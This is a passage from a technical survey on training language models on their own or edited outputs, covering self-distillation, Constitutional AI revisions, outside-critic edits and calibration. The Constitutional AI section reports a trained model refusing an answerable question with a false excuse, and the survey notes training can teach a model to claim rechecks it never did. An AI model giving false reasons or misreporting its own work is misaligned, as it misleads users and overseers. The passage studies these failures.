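When applied to SDPO, CaOPD lowered calibration error in all four settings and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. Qwen scored 80.3% on science with CaOPD, compared with 80.6% under plain SDPO. RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that adds a penalty for poorly calibrated confidence to the reward, reached nearly the same calibration error on the same test but only 65.8% accuracy. For Olmo on science, RLCR was slightly better calibrated than CaOPD but 10.6 points less accurate.

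CaOPD's benefit carried over to a new subject. When a Qwen model trained on tool use answered chemistry questions, its calibration error was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. Zhang and colleagues describe the SDFT result as a collapse, but that overstates the change, because the original model's error on science questions was already 0.587. When the model trained on tool use and then on chemistry, its error was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 with SDFT.

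CaOPD makes the training target depend on what the student can do alone. According to the argument about confident guessing, ordinary SFT lacks this dependence. But CaOPD's confidence number describes the question, not the particular answer. Asked about Wrenfield, the student gives 1871 once in twenty tries. A well-trained model would attach 0.05 to every year it states, including the right one. If the rate were measured from eight attempts, it would be zero about two times in three, and the student would learn to write "Tobias Wrenfield died in 1868. Confidence: 0.0".

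CaOPD makes the stated confidence number honest but leaves the rest of the answer to the informed copy, so if the copy discourages hedging, the prose will still sound certain. The method also needs a way to check answers. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate from the agreement between attempts, but this would produce a high estimate for a misconception that the model repeats every time.

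### How hints remove doubt from the reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on prose. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, with varying amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". The last column here is calculated from their averages.

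| What the model could see | Correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written after reading the solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A solution with its full reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of uncertainty words fell from 182.5 to 8.8, mostly because the answers became seven times shorter, but the rate per token also fell by two-thirds. A teacher that has read the solution has less reason to be uncertain, which is a problem only when a student without the solution learns to write the same way.

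Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. One training set had 800 that it wrote unaided, and the other had 800 that it wrote with the full solution in view.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unaided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

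This is the clearest evidence in the section that a target can do damage because of what its writer had seen, since no stronger model was involved and none of the final answers was wrong. The weakness is again length. The guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones 12,000, so the student may have suffered from learning to do less work, with the missing "maybes" as a symptom.

To investigate the cause, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words. Answers got shorter and scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. Words like "wait" and "check" often introduce a recheck of a step, so a model that avoids them probably also skips the recheck. The experiment shows that suppressing the words lowers scores, but not whether the loss comes from expressing less doubt or from doing less of the work that follows it.

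On-policy training did not remove the problem. With full solutions in the teacher copy's context, SDPO cut the model's score by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO raised both slightly. Removing the reasoning from those solutions reduced the damage. Updating the teacher along with the student, even slowly, increased it, because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which then makes the student more confident still.

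Yet SDPO works well on other tasks, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set on which SDPO beat GRPO has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. A model that has practised one type of calculation hundreds of times can safely stop questioning its own work. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems come from outside it.

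They checked this by training on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen problems, SDPO did worst after training on the smallest sets, and it scored below the original model even after training on the full set. So with small problem sets, SDPO helped only on the problems the model had practised.

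Zhang and colleagues' science results come from the same kind of narrow chemistry questions. Self-distillation improves accuracy most on these questions, and that improvement shrank the overconfidence gap. On varied mathematics, accuracy falls while the signs of doubt disappear, so the gap would probably widen. This is a prediction, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and wording instead of stated confidence.

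Doubt in the reasoning is also different from doubt in the answer. The distilled Qwen model's reasoning about Freddie Keppard was full of uncertainty, but its answer to the user showed none. A model could also reason without words like "hmm" and still end with an honest "I don't know".

### A copy with no outside answer

If the trouble comes from evidence that the student lacks, one solution is to show the copy only what the student could produce. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*. The student attempts a question once, and the copy then reads the question, the finished attempt, and a warning that the attempt may be misleading. This gives the copy hindsight about how the attempt turns out, but no outside facts.

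Across eleven reasoning benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 61.6% to 70.5%. On the same questions, Pan and colleagues also used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. Using the answers as targets for SFT lowered average accuracy to 60.3%, while showing them to the copy as hints, as in OPSD, raised it to 65.0%. The differences were much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model. The method based on the model's own attempts gained 2.1 points, and the other two left the average almost unchanged.

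Without outside answers, the method needs another way to decide which attempts deserve attention. The original model serves as judge and rates each attempt from 1 to 5. The weight of an attempt in the loss is

$$w=\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12 u$$

where $r$ combines the judge's rating with how decisively the judge gave it, and $u$ is the student's average uncertainty while writing. Pan and colleagues want the model to become more confident in correct reasoning that it was unsure of. But an attempt that the judge rates as worthless still gets some weight if the student was unsure, so training could also firm up a guess.

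Whether it does depends on the judge and on how the copy interprets the attempt. In a sample of 200 responses, the judge's rating alone explained 21% of the variation in quality scores from a stronger OpenAI model, and the rating and decisiveness together explained 59%. A judge with the same memory as the student can catch an error in logic, but if a misprint has made both of them certain that Wrenfield died in 1868, the judge can't catch that error.

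## Self-revisions

A model that judges its own answer can also rewrite it, and the rewrite can serve as a training target. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic built the best-known method of this kind in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests and explain its objections, without asking people to label harmful answers.

### Draft, critique and revision

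The supervised stage of the method works as follows:

1. An assistant trained only for helpfulness answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The developers draw one of 16 written principles at random and prompt the assistant to criticise its draft under it, for instance by listing whatever is unethical, dangerous or illegal.
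3. The assistant rewrites the draft in light of the criticism. It now calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. SFT pairs the original prompt with the revised answer, leaving out the draft, the principle and the criticism.

The paper's overview describes the last step as SFT on the final revisions, while its method section describes SFT on the revisions from every revision step. Both versions train a pretrained model rather than the assistant that wrote the revisions, so the targets are, strictly speaking, off-policy. The two models should still share most of their knowledge, because the assistant also began as a pretrained model.

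Many of the targets never went through critique and revision. To keep the model helpful, Bai and colleagues added two unrevised answers from the assistant for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. If they also included all four revisions for each of the 182,831 harmful prompts, about 27% of the targets were unrevised. A question about Wrenfield would presumably count as an ordinary prompt, so the model would not have critiqued its answer.

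### Harmlessness measured, honesty not

Crowd workers who chatted with the models found the one trained on revisions more helpful and more harmless than a pretrained model. It was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, more harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either assistant. Models trained to predict human preferences also scored the revisions, and harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. On inspection, the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

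The critiques contributed surprisingly little. Large models did nearly as well when they rewrote the draft without criticising it first, and Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. This hardly matters for harmlessness, because a model can make an answer milder without working out exactly what was wrong with it. But asking a model to be more accurate won't help it correct a wrong date if it can't tell which date is right.

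None of the 16 principles used for revision mentions truth or confidence, and the study didn't test the trained model's honesty. It did test whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two replies, and it charted how well calibrated those choices were. Both results are about models as judges, so they don't show whether training on revisions made the assistant's own answers more honest.

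The prompts contain one worked example of a revision for honesty. In it, a draft about Mercury's orbit dates a measurement to the 1600s, gives an exact formula for how a force weakens with distance, and cites an advanced theorem. The critique identifies all three as doubtful. The revision replaces the date with the claim that astronomers have known of the effect for at least a century, replaces the formula with the claim that the force weakens faster than Newton's law predicts, and drops the theorem. A good self-revision would treat Wrenfield's death the same way, replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that the model has grounds for. Because the example is part of the prompt, it isn't evidence that the model revises this way.

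### What a revision can add

Training on a model's unrevised answers gives a useful baseline. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

If the targets instead come from a distribution of revisions $r$, the same expression becomes

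$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

so the model learns only from the difference between its revisions and what it would have written anyway. If the revisions give the same mixture of years for Wrenfield's death as the drafts, training should leave that mixture alone.

Real training departs from this ideal. Sumit and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on its own answers to trivia questions. They trained on each answer twice and excluded the least likely tokens when sampling. Accuracy on a separate test barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but confidence rose. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. In a single run that made one pass over samples drawn without excluding any tokens, the variety of the model's answers held steady. Bai and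 colleagues also made only one pass, but if they used all four revisions and the later ones changed only a few words, the model saw nearly the same text several times.

A revision can't add facts from outside, since the critic and the writer are the same model. But it can add a claim that the model usually can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning let models recover many such facts, and a critique gives the model room to reason. Suppose that while writing the critique, the model recalls that Wrenfield's last bridge opened in 1870 and that its builder died the following year. The revision would then give 1871 as the year of the builder's death, an answer the model produces only once in twenty tries when asked directly. Training on that revision pushes the model to state the year without the reasoning that led to it.

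### Is a principle hidden evidence?

A principle counts as privileged context, like the contractor's reference book, because the deployed model doesn't see it. But while a reference book gives the writer grounds for a new assertion, a principle like "Don't help with crimes" only affects what the writer chooses to say.

A principle is also easier to learn than a fact like the year of Wrenfield's death. The same few rules apply to thousands of prompts, so a model can learn them from examples, but it can't work out Wrenfield's dates from other people's. Even drawing the principles at random adds little to the loss that training can't remove, which, by Hossain and colleagues' result, depends on how much the hidden material reveals about the text. Four draws from 16 principles can account for at most $4\ln 16$, or about 11 nats, over a whole answer, while the year of Wrenfield's death accounts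 for about 2.2 nats in a single token.

Principles are mostly harmless as hidden context, but one can do damage when it includes an assumption about the user. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first three revisions state that theft is illegal. The fourth critique, apparently written under a principle about young children, objects that legal consequences may be too intense for them, and the final revision leaves the law out. Nothing in the question suggests that a child asked it. A model trained on the question and the final revision would learn to omit a true and relevant fact for a reason that appears in neither.

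Another of the 16 principles asks for the reply that a caring friend or therapist would give. This principle could lead a model to claim feelings or experiences, the same problem that a contractor's holiday anecdotes create.

### Constitutional AI on a smaller model

The original experiments used models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the method with Llama 3 8B. The model first learned to follow instructions from a public dataset of GPT-4 answers. It then criticised and revised its replies to harmful questions, and Zhang used 10,000 final revisions for SFT. For the second stage, Zhang sampled pairs of answers from the resulting model, had GPT-4o choose the less harmful one, and trained on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

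| | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HEx-PHI) | 71% | 42% |
| First reply (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Follow-up reply (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The average helpfulness score fell by 9.8%, mostly because the score for follow-up replies fell by 19%. The final model also tended to end answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering further help. Zhang traced this to strings of repeated emojis in the revisions. Because the habit involved no facts, it is a good example of a fault that a model can pass to itself through its own text.

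Zhang calls this model collapse and suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment can't establish that because it covers only one model size. Cleaning up the emojis might also have been enough to fix the problem. The experiment tested only the end result, so the losses could come from either stage.

The study doesn't test honesty, but one of its examples is relevant to it. A user asks which bank robbers were most effective at getting away with it. The unrevised draft names John Dillinger. After SFT on revisions, one of the model's two answers says it can't provide any information because this would require "an immense amount of research and analysis". That is almost certainly false, since the draft answered the question without it. The training had taught the model not to answer, and the model gave an excuse instead of the actual reason. GPT-4o preferred that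 answer to the other one. A single example doesn't show how common such excuses are, but a developer could look for them by comparing each stated reason for refusing with what the model could do before training.

### How staying close can still go wrong

Self-revisions are usually attractive because they stay close to the model. They stay close to what the model knows, even when the wording changes almost completely, as it does in the revised reply about the wifi. But a revision can stay close to the model's knowledge and still be dishonest.

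Self-revision will usually leave a false belief in place, since the critic shares it. The critic also normally sees only one draft, which makes it hard to judge where to hedge. Nothing in "Wrenfield died in 1868" shows that the next draft would have given 1874, so the critic may add doubt wherever a topic sounds obscure. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are right. If the critic hedges half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, 60% of the answers are right whether hedged or not, so a reader can't use the hedges to judge accuracy. If it instead hedges 30 of the 40 wrong answers and only 12 of the 60 right ones, 29% of the hedged answers are right, compared with 83% of the rest. Only the second set of targets could teach a model when to be unsure. Showing the critic several independent drafts would be one way to get closer to that set, because the critic could see where they disagree.

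A revision can also refer to work that the deployed model won't do. For example, "Having checked the date again, I can confirm 1874" is already misleading when the model only recalled the date a second time. When SFT pairs that sentence with the question alone, the model learns to say it has rechecked an answer when it hasn't.

### Correcting answers without feedback

Most of these worries matter because a model can't be relied on to improve its answers when it revises them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 10% of its wrong ones. The first drafts would therefore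 have been better training targets than the revisions.

The next experiments used SFT to teach the model to revise, training it on its own corrections. When the training data included only successful corrections, the second attempt was 14.2 percentage points less accurate than the first. Training on wrong answers paired with separately sampled right ones made the second attempt 1.8 points more accurate. SFT fell short for two reasons. One was distribution shift: the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training. The other was that it learned to make few edits or none. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, raised accuracy from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. That training required a checker with access to the correct answers.

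Constitutional AI instead aims to make the first answer good enough to need no revision, so the lack of edits wouldn't count against it. Distribution shift still matters, because the revisions repair the faults of the assistant that wrote the drafts, and the newly trained model will have others.

Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models with no outside feedback. On logic puzzles where a model can check a proposed solution against every condition, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. The test that relied most on knowledge used expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The middle columns here are calculated from the published breakdown.

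| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 63% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 52% | 19% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |

All five models improved, but only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly. Four of the five abandoned more than half of their right answers, which suggests that many of those answers were guesses and that the revisions were often guesses too. Stav and colleagues found that revision helped more on the types of task in a reasoning benchmark where answers were easier to verify. A model can't verify a date of death by thinking about it, so Wrenfield probably belongs with the exam questions rather than the puzzles.

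Stronger models may not fix this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models fix a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to correct. The table shows no such trend, but the idea fits a firmly held misprint, which a model would only confirm on a second look.

Repeated revision can also raise a model's confidence without giving it new evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that calibration error tended to rise as they refined their answers to multiple-choice questions over several rounds. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that self-correction settles on a stable answer, and attributes its benefits to reduced uncertainty. Reduced uncertainty is welcome when the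 answer is right, but it makes the model less honest when it is still guessing.

Huang and colleagues also tried SFT on refined answers. This improved accuracy and calibration for Llama 2 7B, but gave a distilled reasoning model the lowest accuracy of any method and one of the highest calibration errors. The refined answers came from an earlier study's dataset, so the results don't isolate the effect of training a model on its own revisions.

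### Constitutions in current training

Anthropic still trains with a constitution, though a much longer one. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". That alone doesn't mean Claude's targets still come from the 2022 loop.

In a post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often not enough, and that teaching the principles behind it can work better. Combining the two appeared to work best. Anthropic also got consistent gains from improving the quality of the responses in the training data. Teaching the principles directly makes them less hidden, so a model that has learned why it should decline the question about bank robbers has less need to give an excuse.

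Developers can test whether a model has absorbed such principles. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions that would all seem defensible to someone who hasn't read the constitution. Only one of the four follows the constitution, and the model has to choose without seeing the text. This test doesn't measure whether the model is honest about facts.

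Two other studies bear more directly on honesty. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) aligned models to two different constitutions. The models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on a broad test of knowledge, but 7% of one model's replies to a separate set of prompts contained misinformation, compared with none of the other's. The choice of constitution seems to have affected the models' replies more than their knowledge. The model that gave misinformation also made violent or harmful suggestions three times as often as the other, so it may simply have complied with bad requests.

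Ho and Fan (2025), in *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement*, scored answers before and after self-revision on 930 questions meant to test honesty. For ten models, adding a critique and a rewrite to an existing prompting method raised a combined score for honesty and helpfulness by 1.4 to 4.3%. The gain is small and hard to interpret. The critique prompt covered much the same three qualities that GPT-4o then used to grade the answers, so the models were revising to meet the criteria they would be graded on. Many of the questions also concern things that no text-only assistant can do, such as sensing the physical world or looking up live information. A stock disclaimer is an honest answer to those from any model, whereas an honest answer about Wrenfield's year of death depends on what the particular model can recall. And because Ho and Fan only prompted the models, the result doesn't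 show whether the improvement would survive SFT on the revised answers without the critiques.

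## Outputs edited by an outside critic

A model that revises its own draft will usually keep a false date to which it assigns high probability, but an outside critic with a reference book can correct the date. Most of the words in the edited output still come from the model, though the changes may depend on facts it never learned.

Some developers have people edit the outputs. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes annotators improving the answer they had just preferred, so some examples had three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Researchers more often use a stronger model to edit the outputs.

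### Deletions, hedges and insertions

Suppose the model drafts "Tobias Wrenfield was born in 1807, built railway bridges and died in 1868." The true dates are 1809 and 1871. The model always gives 1807 because of a misprint, while 1868 is a guess that appears in 30% of its drafts. A critic could change the draft in several ways:

| Edit | Training target | Unknown claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Tobias Wrenfield built railway bridges." | None |
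| Hedge | "Tobias Wrenfield built railway bridges, perhaps lived from 1807 to 1868, but I'm not sure of the dates." | None |
| Insertion | "Tobias Wrenfield was born in 1809, built railway bridges and died in 1871." | Two |

The insertion changes only three digits, but it is the only edit that requires the model to assert something new. Some insertions don't require this. For example, if the model gets a date right in nine drafts out of ten and the critic corrects it in the tenth, the model could already recall the correct date.

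Deletions and hedges can still misrepresent what the model knows, because a critic with a reference book checks whether a claim is true, not whether the model can recall it. This critic hedges 1807 even though the model never doubts that year. In the one draft in twenty that gives 1871, the critic leaves the year unchanged, so a lucky guess becomes a training target.

Methods that add hedges differ in how they choose which claims to hedge. *LoGU* (2024) turns refuted claims into expressions of uncertainty and leaves supported claims unchanged. It also builds bad examples that hedge the supported claims, to penalise needless doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) chooses each hedge according to the model's own confidence and doesn't change what the model asserts. Both rules would hedge most guesses about Wrenfield's death. For the misprint, LoGU's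 rule would always add a hedge and the confidence-based rule never would. The confidence-based target is more honest. LoGU's target warns the reader about a real error, but the model can't tell which of its other beliefs came from misprints, so it may just learn to doubt some of them at random.

A hedge can also go after the answer. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps the original response and appends a list of the claims the model is unsure of, or a general warning if there are more than ten such claims. The model still trains on the unknown claims, as in R-Tuning, but with an accurate label.

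Deletion is harder in a chain of reasoning, where later steps may depend on the deleted one. *ROSS* (2026) lets the critic keep only word-for-word passages from the model's solution. If these passages don't form a complete, correct solution, the critic has to drop the example "instead of manufacturing missing reasoning".

### Correcting image descriptions

Yang and colleagues, whose definition of on-policy text came up earlier, tested inserted corrections on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. Their method, OPA-DPO (for "on-policy alignment"), has four steps:

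1. The model answers 4,800 prompts, each about an image.
2. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, compares each answer with the image and a reference answer. It grades every sentence, makes the smallest changes that correct the errors, and adds missing information if the answer needs it.
3. SFT on the edited answers and the reference answers makes both more probable.
4. A modified form of DPO trains the model to prefer both over its original answers. The model from step 3 is the starting point and the frozen reference.

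In one example, GPT-4V changed a potted plant to a vase of flowers and added a sentence about a Christmas tree. Yang and colleagues point out hallucinations in GPT-4V's feedback on the same picture.

They tested the models on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images. The table gives the hallucination rate (the share of descriptions with invented content) and coverage (the share of objects in the images that the descriptions mention).

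| | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO step only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Both steps | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

The SFT row is the most interesting one on distance. Training on outside text cut hallucinations by a third, and the models mentioned slightly more real objects than before. If distant targets simply caused false claims, hallucinations should have increased.

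The full method cut hallucinations by about two-thirds for the 7-billion-parameter model, partly by making its outputs more cautious. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often.

The paper's abstract reports an additional reduction of 13.26% over the previous best method, RLAIF-V. This figure is the drop from 16.2% to 11.6%, or 4.6 percentage points, divided by the original model's 34.7%. RLAIF-V used 16,000 examples and no edits, since the model wrote both answers in each pair. It still did better than OPA-DPO on another hallucination test, MMHal-Bench, with a rate of 38% against 45%.

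RLHF-V is the only model in the comparison that used human corrections, and it used 1,400 of them. Its hallucination rate was 25.1%, compared with 31.8% for the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, but its coverage was only 46.1%.

### Can a model learn an answer it would almost never give?

Yang and colleagues justify the SFT step with their claim that DPO can "never" teach an answer whose probability starts near zero. The model that best satisfies DPO's objective is

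$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If the reference probability is zero, the product is zero whatever the reward. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument and calls such answers "mathematically impossible to learn".

Real models never give a text a probability of zero, though, and a large enough reward can make up for a small probability. Suppose an edited answer starts out ten billion times less likely than the draft. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in the OPA-DPO experiments, the two become equally likely at the optimum if the edited answer's reward is higher by $0.1\times\ln 10^{10}$, or about 2.3. In the preference model behind DPO, that gap means a judge would choose the edited answer 91% of the time, which is not an extreme preference.

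Long texts also normally have near-zero probabilities, even when the model wrote them. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gave its own correct solutions an average log-probability of −83, or about one in 10<sup>36</sup>.

A more practical worry is that DPO's updates shrink as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In the example above, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 when the two answers become equally likely, which slows learning but doesn't stop it. If the preferred answer differs from the draft throughout and needs a gain of 100 nats to catch up, the weight falls to about 1/22,000 and training may well stall. This is a reasonable objection to using someone else's whole essay as the preferred answer, but it applies much less to a draft with a few corrected words.

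DPO alone hardly changed the average log-probability the model assigned to 200 heavily revised answers. But the model's hallucination rate fell from 34.7% to 22.6%, so training can reduce false claims without making the corrections much more likely.

An experiment on mathematics suggests that DPO's loss is a bigger obstacle than the tie to the reference model. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B with as few changes as possible. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected solutions, without an SFT step. DPO barely changed its average score on mathematics, from 46.8% to 46.9%. They then tried a loss that treats the two solutions separately:

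$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta g_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta g_l)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gains of the corrected and wrong solutions over the same frozen reference model. The score rose to 51.5%. In Lin and Han's runs, DPO reduced its loss mostly by making the wrong solution less likely, whereas the separate loss has to make the corrected solution more likely.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a different proof that off-policy training leaves a model's most probable false answer in place. Its inequality shows that the false token stays more probable than every correct token other than the one in the training example. So training on "1871" may not help "I'm not sure" overtake "1868", but the proof doesn't rule out that "1871" overtakes it.

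The SFT step in OPA-DPO avoids the supposed barrier by training directly on the distant text. This moves the model towards the edited answers, which then count as on-policy. On those answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's average KL divergence from the original was 0.039 nats per token after DPO alone and 0.276 after SFT alone. If unknown facts in targets teach a model to guess, the harm would occur in the SFT step. The ablation doesn't show that the edited text had to become probable before DPO, because SFT also added two epochs of training at a learning rate 20 times higher.

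### Seeing a fact and remembering one

SFT on outside corrections probably did no such harm here because the evidence for the corrections was in the picture. When GPT-4V added a Christmas tree, LLaVA had the same tree in its input, so it could learn to look more carefully and apply that skill to the next image. A question about Wrenfield's death doesn't contain the year, and learning one engineer's dates doesn't help with another's.

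In terms of the imitation gap, the loss that training can't remove is zero if the image fully determines the description. In practice it may be slightly higher, because LLaVA-1.5 takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, and an editor with a sharper view could add details that the model can't detect.

So OPA-DPO's success is good evidence about corrections a model can check against its input, such as corrections to a document summary, but weak evidence about facts it must recall from memory. In addition, AMBER counts invented objects but does not measure whether the model sounds overconfident.

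Other work on image descriptions avoids inserting corrections into the model's answers. Yu and colleagues sample several answers from the model and train a classifier to mark each one as hallucinated or not. The classifier receives the correct answer but only selects among the model's own answers. If every answer to a prompt contains a hallucination, they discard the prompt, because even the best of those answers can teach the model something false. The method cut the smaller LLaVA's hallucination rate by 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and 79.5% on Object HalBench.

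*HII-DPO* (2026) also has the model write both answers, and looks for pairs that are identical until a sentence where only one contains a hallucination. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses 5,200 of the model's verified self-corrections and reports better results than with answers from proprietary models. A model can correct itself in this setting because it can look at the image again.

### Moving expert answers towards the model

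Trimming a human answer to the facts the model can recall keeps most of the writer's wording. Several recent methods instead keep an expert's content and reword it to suit the model.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao and colleagues sample ten solutions to each mathematics problem and keep a correct one if any exists. Otherwise, they show the model an expert's solution and ask it to solve the problem again in its own way. If that also fails, they use the expert's text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave 28,752 of the model's own solutions, 11,620 retold ones and 7,634 by experts. SFT on this mixture raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 30.3%, versus 23.2% for SFT on expert solutions alone.

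Most of the gain in closeness to the model's own outputs came from problems the model could already solve. On those, replacing the expert's solution with the model's own raised the average log-probability from −184 to −83. On problems that needed the expert's help, retelling the expert's solution raised it only from −281 to −259. Each solution's log-probability is summed over its tokens, so differences in length may account for some of the change.

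Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, 2026) point out that a model may assign high probability to a rewrite only when the expert's solution and the instruction to rewrite it are in its context. They therefore use reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter, rewarding text to which the model assigns high probability given the question alone. SFT on medical exam questions lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on general tests by 21.3%. When the training answers came from a rewriter trained only on mathematics, that score fell by 4.4%, and the medical score was 63.9%, compared with 64.8% without the rewriter.

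The rewriter earns a reward only if its answer agrees with the expert's. If the expert's answer depends on a drug interaction that the model has never learned, the rewrite will normally state that interaction in more familiar words, which lowers surprisal but keeps the unknown claim. The study measured accuracy and forgetting, so the results don't show whether the familiar wording makes the model more or less likely to guess confidently.

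ReDraft, by Zhang and colleagues, starts from the model's failed answer instead of the expert's. The model corrects its answer using the expert's as a reference, and a program checks the result. They trained two models to count objects, read clocks and solve picture puzzles. On average, ReDraft raised accuracy on these tasks by 56.9 points and lowered scores on older abilities by 1.5 points. SFT on the expert answers raised accuracy by 52.9 points and lowered scores on older abilities by 16.6.

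The instructions for those revisions included the correct answer, which the model could copy. When the instructions gave only the expert's worked response, the 3-billion-parameter model repaired 0.6% of its failed clock readings, and a 32-billion-parameter model repaired 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the outside expert edit the small model's drafts. The edited drafts had a median perplexity of 3.29, between 1.75 for the model's own answers and 8.16 for the expert's. Training on the edited drafts gave 85.8% accuracy on clocks, compared with 76.4% for SFT on the expert's answers. Scores on older abilities were only slightly better, at 72.5% compared with 71.8%.

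Keeping targets close to the draft doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. When Lin and Han used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on the minimally corrected mathematics solutions, its instruction-following score still fell from 83.0% to 80.0%. They also found that SFT on the corrected solutions made the wrong ones more likely, because the two versions shared so much text. The same could happen with an edited biography, since SFT on "Wrenfield died in 1871" also reinforces "Wrenfield died in", which commits the model to naming a year.

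### Correcting only a few tokens

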